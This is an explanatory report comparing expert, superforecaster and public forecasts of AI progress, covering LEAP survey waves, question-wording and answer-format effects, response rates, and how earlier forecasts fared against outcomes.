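Another question was about AGI, which the institute defines by non-physical work alone. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

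Because 2050 is a conditional date, the experts' overall 50% date is later. Combining their answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, on the scale that puts electricity at level 8 and credit cards at level 7. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. About 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

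Superforecasters were more cautious than the experts in 2025, predicting less progress in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. By the spring of 2026, they nearly matched the experts' forecasts of overall impact, and their dates for AGI and eight-hour tasks were slightly earlier than the experts'.

Two later waves covered the consequences of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts of whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The public was therefore less pessimistic than the experts, the reverse of Pew's result on harm. Pew let respondents decide what counted as "major harm" and how likely "very likely" was, whereas LEAP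 set a threshold and asked for a probability. A person can be very worried about AI in general and still think a particular disaster is unlikely.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which ran in June and July 2026. Panelists forecast outcomes such as deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. The public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but predicted a smaller difference between the two scenarios. Some of the public's lower forecasts of AI's impact may therefore come from doubts about what capable AI would change rather than how soon it will arrive.

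### A question that events had overtaken

Some polls now ask whether AI will gain abilities it already has. On November 21, 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. By then AI had solved at least two such problems from the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

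On September 8, OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The other was the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, the day before the YouGov poll, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof written with the company's model Claude. The team that maintains the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the next day that the proof was correct, according to a Taiwanese news report (陳, 2026, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*).

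A person who answered "no" to YouGov was therefore mistaken about the present, so the answer can't count as a forecast of slow progress. Other surveys could have the same problem. If experts hear about an advance months before most people do, some of the gap between experts and the public will reflect what each group knows about current AI rather than what it expects next.

### Disagreement among experts

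LEAP's experts disagree a great deal. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth.

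Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%. So if the experts came to agree on their median forecasts, about half of the variation would remain.

LEAP provides little evidence that experts disagree along professional lines, with economists skeptical and people in the industry enthusiastic. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question with a clear bearing on AI progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The small excess might reflect real differences, or it might arise because the same people answered many related questions. Differences between fields are much smaller than differences within them, so a forecaster's field is a poor guide to their forecast.

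Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

Even people who study AI forecasting closely can reach different timelines from the same evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when Epoch AI quoted him, while Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much can be inferred from those scores about progress toward human-level machines, so more benchmark results will not settle the dispute unless they first agree on how to interpret them.

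The spread is wider still among rank-and-file researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that some respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected human-level machines within a few years, while others expected them to take hundreds of years. A member of the public who expects AGI in 2030, or in 2100, can find well-qualified researchers who agree.

### The leaders of AI companies

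The best-known forecasts come from a few people whose dates are much earlier than the median expert's. The institute collected several of them when it launched LEAP:

| Company leader | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
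| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something that could reasonably be called AGI in perhaps five to ten years |

The institute summarizes the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That range excludes Hassabis's forecast of 2030 to 2035.

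LEAP's experts were far more cautious. The average expert expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", the scenario closest to the leaders' claims. Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, below the 6.8% implied by the past trend.

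Company leaders may be worth listening to because they see new models months before anyone else and know what their researchers plan to try next. Some of their forecasts are also poor advertising, since few customers or voters will welcome a warning of mass unemployment. In mathematics, progress has so far been closer to what Amodei expected than to what the panel expected. In March 2025 his company anticipated AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026.

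Critics of AI company leaders' predictions usually point to the leaders' incentives. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, repeats *The Economist*'s suspicion that the boldest predictions are sometimes partly publicity. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on an online forum, went further, arguing that no amount of intelligence or ability can outweigh the incentives of running such a company. They suggested treating the leaders' statements as "a weak data point".

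Selection may matter as much as incentives. People who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to found a company to build it, so those who lead such companies were probably optimists before they had any inside knowledge. Their forecasts are also vague. Only Musk's date had passed by LEAP's eighth wave. The best model could then reliably do software tasks of about an hour and a half, which is hard to reconcile with AI being smarter than any human. But Musk did not say how he would measure intelligence, so he could dispute that.

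LEAP partly tests whether inside knowledge leads people to forecast earlier dates. If it did, panelists from the AI industry should predict faster progress than professors and policy specialists, but as a group they did not. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panelists work at leading AI companies, and not all of those 20 will have seen unreleased models. Comparing those 20 with the rest of the panel would be more informative, although with so few people it could detect only a large difference.

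### Why did the gap change direction?

In 2017 and 2018 the public expected faster progress than experts did, but in LEAP it expects slower progress. The respondents, the questions, and the experts' beliefs all changed in between.

LEAP's public sample is unusual because it consists of people who regularly take part in forecasting studies. They may have learned that dramatic change is rare and that it is safer to stay close to current values. Murphy and colleagues' comparison of accurate and inaccurate participants does not show whether this affected the forecasts, because both groups had taken part in such studies before. However, how researchers recruited non-experts seems to have made little difference in the earlier surveys. Walsh's self-selected readers and Zhang and Dafoe's representative sample both gave dates decades before the experts'.

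The group of experts also changed, from conference authors to a group that includes economists and policy specialists. This probably had little effect, since LEAP found no clear differences between experts from different fields.

Changes in expert opinion explain more of the gap between experts and the public. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047, while the share of the public expecting it by the end of the 2030s hardly changed from one year to the next. LEAP's repeated question on AI's impact shows the same contrast on a smaller scale, with the gap growing from 0.68 to 0.81 levels over nine months. About five-sixths of the final gap already existed when LEAP began. That part might have opened in the years after ChatGPT's release, but nobody asked both groups the same question before and after.

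However, changes in expert forecasts cannot explain the whole reversal. The experts' date of 2047 is still 21 years later than the public's 50% date in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, so if only experts had changed their forecasts, the public would still expect human-level AI first.

The remaining possible explanation is the wording of the questions. The surveys in which the public expected faster progress asked about human-level intelligence, which respondents could picture however they liked, and many may have pictured something fairly close. In YouGov's 2026 poll *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% of Americans said AI already thinks better than the average person, and another 25% said it thinks about as well. Someone who believes this has no reason to give a late date for a machine that matches a typical human.

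Most LEAP questions are about a specific quantity and give its current value. A respondent who knows little about FrontierMath or METR's benchmark might reasonably guess a number not far above that value, while an expert who has watched the scores climb is more likely to extrapolate. The less informed respondent could therefore expect "human-level AI" within a few years and also expect eight-hour software tasks to remain out of reach until 2037, without noticing that the two forecasts conflict.

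*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found no gap between the median forecasts of AI researchers and the US public for the first AI system with subjective experience. In both groups, the median date by which respondents gave such a system a 50% chance of existing was 2050. The topic is as open to interpretation as human-level intelligence, but researchers have no benchmark for it and no special knowledge of when it might arrive, which may be why their median matched the public's.

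On the evidence so far, the reversal is well established for specific measures of progress, at least among the kind of people who join forecasting panels. But none of these surveys shows the public giving a later date than experts for human-level AI. Wave 8 of LEAP came closest to testing this because it defined AGI in detail, but the institute's summary gives dates only for experts and superforecasters.

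## How can expert and public answers be compared fairly?

Question wording may explain part of the reversal between the early surveys and LEAP, so a gap between experts and the public means little unless both groups answered the same question. The answer format and survey date should match too. Readers also need to know how the researchers found each group, how they handled answers of "never", and how many invited people replied.

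Few comparisons meet all these conditions. Polls on whether AI is moving "too fast" clearly do not, because they measure what people want rather than what they expect. Other failures are harder to spot but can have large effects. In surveys of AI researchers, changing only the wording of a question can move their forecasts by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2016, AI Impacts asked one group of machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and another group when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labor). AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median estimate for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation. Katja Grace's team published figures of 45 and 122 years from the same survey, but calculated them by averaging the curves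 fitted to each person's answers and pooling two answer formats.

If occupations are made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the researchers predicted it would come 50 years later. They even predicted that the automation of AI research, a single occupation, would come ten years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and most of the difference must come from the questions.

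The 2023 survey had the same problem. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and of full automation by 2116, based on 774. The difference has been more than sixty years in all three of their surveys, so one unusual sample does not explain it.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and full automation questions produced different dates, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then when an occupation they expected to be among the last would be. Thinking about such an occupation first probably leads people to give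 a later date for all jobs.

Another explanation, from Sarma and colleagues, is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both survey questions told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", though some may have thought about adoption anyway. One could also argue that an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks, because somebody has to coordinate them and answer for the result. That might justify a somewhat later date for occupations, but hardly one 69 years later.

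Suppose a poll now found that the public expected "human-level AI" in 2060. That is 13 years later than the researchers' date for HLMI and 56 years earlier than their date for full automation. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey of experts to report either that the public seems to expect slower progress than researchers do or that it seems to expect faster progress.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

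In a fixed-probability question, respondents give the year by which an event is, say, 50% likely to have happened. In a fixed-year question, they give the probability that it will have happened by a given year. Both answers are points on a curve of probability over time, and a perfectly consistent forecaster would produce the same curve in either format. AI Impacts gave each format to half of its respondents. The table shows some of the medians from 2016.

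| Milestone | Years until 50% likely | Probability within 20 years | Probability within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automated | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson automated | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon automated | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher automated | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| HLMI (every task) | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |

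Researchers' answers imply later dates when they give probabilities for fixed years than when they name a year themselves. Those who named a year thought HLMI would be 50% likely in 40 years, while those who gave probabilities thought it only 30% likely by then. For the job of surgeon, the 50% date was 30 years away when researchers named a year and 50 years away when they gave probabilities.

Answers in the two formats differ more for more distant milestones. The 50% date for automating truck drivers, the nearest milestone, was ten years away in both formats. The chance of automating AI researchers within 50 years was 50% in one format and 10% in the other. People probably have firmer views about trucks than about the automation of science, and the format affects their answers more when their views are vague. Human-level AI attracts the most attention in comparisons with the public, and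 it is among the milestones most vulnerable to this problem.

In 2023, the researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (roughly 2040) in the fixed-probability format and 34 years away (roughly 2057) in the fixed-year format. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years from the combined answers in 2022, so the question format can't explain the move toward earlier dates between the surveys.

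Neither format is known to be more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that psychologists had found the same effect in other forecasts but had not settled which answers to trust, so Grace's team averaged the two. The average depends less on either format, but it could still be wrong.

AI Impacts also got later dates from the fixed-year format when it tried most of its questions on non-experts, who were workers from the online job platform Mechanical Turk. A comparison can therefore be fair in either format if both groups get the same one. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 comparison, the public sample gave probabilities for fixed years, while the researchers' date combined both formats. This mismatch should have made the public's date later, but it was 35 years earlier than the researchers', so the format can't have created that gap.

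Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to the format of the question. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of human extinction from AI when they answered in percentages. The median was about one in 15 million when they gave odds of "one in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues cite this as an extreme case and suggest that AI researchers might be less susceptible because they have more practice with numbers. If so, a change of format could move the public's answers more than the experts' and create a gap by itself.

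The figures respondents see before answering also matter. Murphy and colleagues told LEAP's panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4%. The experts forecast 18% by 2030, nine times the figure they saw, and the public forecast 10%, five times that figure. The comparison between the groups is still fair because everyone saw the same figure, but both forecasts might have been higher with the corrected one.

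### One survey for both groups

The cleanest comparison so far is about subjective experience in AI rather than progress in AI and robotics. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person perspective, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Each respondent got one of the two formats. The table gives the medians.

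| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists already (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

The two groups' answers are close when both are asked in the same format, but not when the formats differ. A straight line between the fixed-year answers for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2071 for the researchers and 2078 for the public. If Dreksler's team had asked the researchers for probabilities and the public for years, the public would have appeared to expect conscious machines about 20 years sooner than the researchers, even though neither format shows such a gap.

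Fixed-year questions produced higher probabilities than fixed-probability questions in the near term and lower ones in the long term, whereas in AI Impacts' surveys they made forecasts later throughout. The fixed-probability medians imply a chance of about 18% by 2034, but people gave 25% and 30% when asked about that year directly. One possible reason is that unsure people avoid extreme numbers, which raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

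These calculations use group medians and may exaggerate the effect. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference in 50% dates between the formats.

Their survey also shows the problem with leaving out "never" as an answer, as the fixed-probability format did. The public's median date for a 90% chance was 2075, yet their median chance that it would never happen was 25%. A person who holds both views is inconsistent, because a 25% chance of "never" leaves at most a 75% chance by any year. Some respondents probably named a year because the form required one.

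The public and the researchers gave matching 50% dates, but the public was significantly more inclined to think that machines would never have subjective experience. Without the question about "never", the survey would have missed this disagreement.

Dropping "never" answers can hide a gap between experts and the public in the same way. Suppose 5 of 100 experts and 30 of 100 members of the public say "never", and the rest of each group gives the same spread of dates. If the researchers drop the "never" answers, the medians match. If they count them as later than any year, the experts' median moves only to the 53rd percentile of the dated answers, while the public's moves to the 71st. Grace and colleagues kept such answers by recording them as 100 million years, and found that the exact number made no difference. In their 2022 survey, they had used the latest year that anyone else gave. Either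 method works for a comparison if the researchers apply it to both groups.

Dreksler's team also asked respondents to guess what both groups would answer. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the true medians. But in the fixed-probability format, each group guessed its own date accurately and apparently guessed too early a date only for the other group. People may not know what the experts think, so asking them whether they agree with the experts is no substitute for asking both groups the same question.

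### Dates, samples and response rates

Surveying experts and the public at the same time matters more when opinions are changing quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, so the two years between Zhang and Dafoe's public sample and the researchers' survey probably had little effect on the comparison. Between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, the date moved by 13 years. A public poll from the start of that period and an expert survey from the end of it could show a 13-year gap even if the two groups had agreed all along.

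Even a few weeks' difference in when people answer can matter now. In LEAP's eighth wave, which was open for three weeks, panelists forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was twice the previous best and close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours. Only panelists who answered after the result was published could have known about it. If one group had tended to answer later than the other, that alone could have produced a gap between their forecasts.

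The makeup of each sample also affects the comparison. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America said 74 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports no comparable difference by seniority or number of citations. Most surveys of the public cover only Americans, whereas surveys of researchers are international. If Zhang and Dafoe had compared American adults with only the researchers who had studied in North America, the researchers' date would have been about 2090 instead of 2061, and the gap between the two groups would have been 64 years instead of 35.

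The lower a survey's response rate, the more biased its results could be, though a low rate doesn't mean they are biased. Suppose half of the researchers who reply to a survey expect some milestone by 2050, but only 40% of those who ignore it do. With a 15% response rate, the survey finds 50%, while the true figure for everyone invited is 41.5%. The response rate in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received Dreksler and colleagues' invitation took part.

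These rates are normal for surveys of this kind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace cites a review in which the median response rate was 26%, but only around 10% would be expected for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. To reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions, her team offered $50 for taking part and kept the topic of the invitation vague ("the future of AI progress").

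The team also looked up public information on 589 people who had not replied and compared them with 369 who had. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. But most such characteristics had no clear link to a person's forecast. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the results. We still don't know how the 85% who did not reply would have answered, but these findings make a large bias less likely.

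The same check is usually impossible for the public, because researchers recruit from people who have already signed up to take surveys. Dreksler's team recruited its public sample through Prolific, a survey platform, and matched it to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Such matching can't correct for whatever makes people join a survey platform.

The main comparisons between experts and the public meet these conditions to different degrees.

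| Comparison | Question and format | Date | Samples | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Same for both groups | Same | Self-selected readers; no response rate for the experts | On the menu for both groups |
| Zhang and Dafoe's public and Grace's researchers | Different definitions; formats only partly matched | Two years apart | Representative public; 21% of the researchers replied | Public could express it only through low probabilities |
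| Dreksler and colleagues | Same for both groups | Same | Matched public; 6.2% of the researchers replied | Not allowed in one format, but covered by a separate question |
| Murphy and colleagues | Same for both groups | Same survey waves | Experts chosen by the organizers; public used to forecasting studies | Rarely relevant, since most questions ask for a quantity on a given date |

Walsh's comparison is weaker in its samples than in its questions, while Zhang and Dafoe's is weaker in its questions. Both still found gaps in the same direction, which makes it more likely that part of the early gap was real.

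### A vote share that became a probability

Two groups' answers to the same question may not be comparable if people understand the question differently. This probably happened with one of the 18 questions in LEAP's first report. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

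In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online forum post, the writer Yarrow Bouchard objected that predicting Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote is not the same as giving him a 55% chance of winning the election. If he is expected to get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 90%. Similarly, a person who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" has not said how likely rapid progress is.

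In an example adapted from an analysis by another forum member, who writes as titotal, Dana thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway, since people will judge the same events differently. On average, she should expect about 36% to choose "rapid" (23% of 90 plus 77% of 20). That is also her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by their squared error, which titotal says it does. If it scored them by the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

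Working backward, if Dana had answered 23%, she would have thought rapid progress only about 4% likely. The published average could therefore correspond to very different beliefs, depending on how the panelists expected one another to vote. Most of them probably didn't do this calculation. One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was, and others may well have done the same, so nobody can now tell which question each answer addresses.

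The institute chose this wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast of rapid progress impossible to score, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the question separates a stubborn person's own view from what their colleagues will think. As titotal replied, a single answer can't separate the two. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. The proposed remedy was to ask for the probability directly and add a second question that can be scored.

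The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. That seems right for the gap between experts and the public, which appears in many questions about ordinary quantities.

But the error does undermine one apparent exception. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most other questions, but its average for "rapid" was 26%, slightly higher than the experts' 23%. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the samples are large. Confusion is more likely, because the three answers had to add up to 100%. A person with no idea what to expect might put a third on each, so a group with more such people would average closer to 33%.

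Bouchard also thought the scenarios could bias the answers, because even the slow one describes considerable progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that they could still pick the slow scenario as the best match, and that some panelists thought it had already come true. Both points could be correct, but only a test with different scenarios would show how much the scenarios influenced the answers.

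### Turning a conditional date into an overall one

LEAP's question about AGI has a different problem, which arithmetic can mostly fix. The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065.

The overall chance of AGI by some year is the chance that it comes before 2100, multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year if it comes before 2100. The first chance is 80%, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the second chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). This is halfway between the 50% that the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. If the second chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches 62.5% in about 2058.

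The overall 50% date depends on the chance of AGI before 2100. It would be about 2053 if that chance were 90%, and about 2063 if it were 70%. If the chance were below 50%, there would be no 50% date before 2100, however early the conditional date was.

After conversion, the institute's forecast is about 11 years later than the one Grace and colleagues found for HLMI, although the unconverted dates, 2050 and 2047, are only three years apart. This is surprising because HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so it should take longer than AGI. The two surveys asked different experts, and the institute's question also requires a majority of the panel to recognize AGI when it arrives.

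The figure of 2058 is still only approximate, because it combines the median answers to two questions. The person who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other. An example with three imaginary panelists shows how much this can matter.

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
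| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median gives 16%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could produce a small error or a figure that is too low. The institute could avoid the error by using the second method, which requires the individual data.

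### How far the two groups overlap

Even after these corrections, the gap between two medians does not show how much the groups' answers overlap. If every expert said 2050 and every member of the public said 2045, there would be no overlap. If answers in both groups ranged from 2030 to 2200, the same five-year gap would be small compared with the spread within each group. An effect size measures the gap relative to that spread.

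Researchers usually measure the difference between groups in standard deviations, which describe how far answers typically lie from the average. On average, Walsh's readers marked about five more occupations as at risk than his AI experts did, a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would mark more occupations than a randomly chosen AI expert about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

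LEAP's equivalent is Cliff's delta. Murphy and colleagues compared every expert with every member of the public. They took the share of pairs in which the expert expected faster progress and subtracted the share in which the member of the public did. Across the questions with a clear bearing on AI progress, the result was 16 percentage points. If no pairs were tied, the expert expected faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. If a tenth were tied, the figures would be 53% and 37%.

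On this measure, Walsh's result of 64% corresponds to a delta of about 28 points, so his gap on occupations was larger than LEAP's overall gap and went in the opposite direction. Deltas on some individual LEAP questions were similar in size, at 29 points for work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, 28 for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040, and 26 for the share of ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles in 2030. These gaps look larger when medians are compared. For autonomous vehicles, the experts' median was 20% of trips and the public's was 12%, yet the public forecast would be higher in more than a third of the pairs.

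The direction of the difference between expert and public answers can even change within one question. For 2027, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to have a larger share of sales than the experts did, by 19 points of delta. For 2030 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for 2040 the experts expected a larger share. A comparison based on only one of these years would have missed that the experts expected a slower start and a larger effect later.

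Effect sizes also guard against reading too much into statistical significance. A significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and in a sample as large as LEAP's, even a tiny gap can be significant. In their cautious forecasts for autonomous vehicles in 2027, the experts and the public differed significantly, but the delta was only 8.5 points. If there were no ties, the expert gave the higher figure in 54 out of 100 pairings of an expert with a member of the public.

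Murphy and colleagues calculated the deltas without the weights that match the public sample to the US population, so the deltas describe the people who joined the panel. The overlap between experts and Americans in general could be larger or smaller.

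## How accurate have expert forecasts been, and have they beaten the public's?

Since 2022 several projects have collected short-term forecasts of benchmark scores, mathematical breakthroughs and company revenues. Many of the outcomes are now known, and they are the best evidence so far on whether experts forecast AI more accurately than the public does.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Before those projects, researchers had to rely on whatever predictions people had published. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, in forms such as a range of years, a date by which it was 50% likely, or the phrase "within thirty years". Armstrong converted each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range, or the median when a prediction summarized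 several experts' opinions.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions, whose dates had passed without human-level AI, showed much the same pattern. They saw no sign that experts added anything of value on this question.

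That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database never recorded who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the entry "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. They therefore counted experts who argued from a model as non-experts, and non-experts who deferred to experts as experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

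| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' forecasts now look similar to futurists', while people outside the first three groups expected the longest wait. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, so the exact percentages mean little.

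Neither version of the comparison measures accuracy. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that it would arrive by then was wrong, whoever made it. The resemblance between the failed predictions and the rest is also partly automatic, because only predictions that named a fairly early date could have failed by 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument has held up better than their data. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that needs only steady work and progress that needs a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They suggested that its age was a sign it was not about to be solved, and the AI-assisted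 proof came 14 years later.

### Four surprises in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced the first large set of expert AI forecasts with known outcomes. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Four of those outcomes concerned what AI systems could do, and the table shows how likely each group had thought they were.

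| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One such surprise proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but four are harder to dismiss. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But they were not independent, because a general speedup in language models would raise all four together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

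The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but this may not have been because they knew more. The experts also expected faster progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists are more optimistic about their own technology, and this happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

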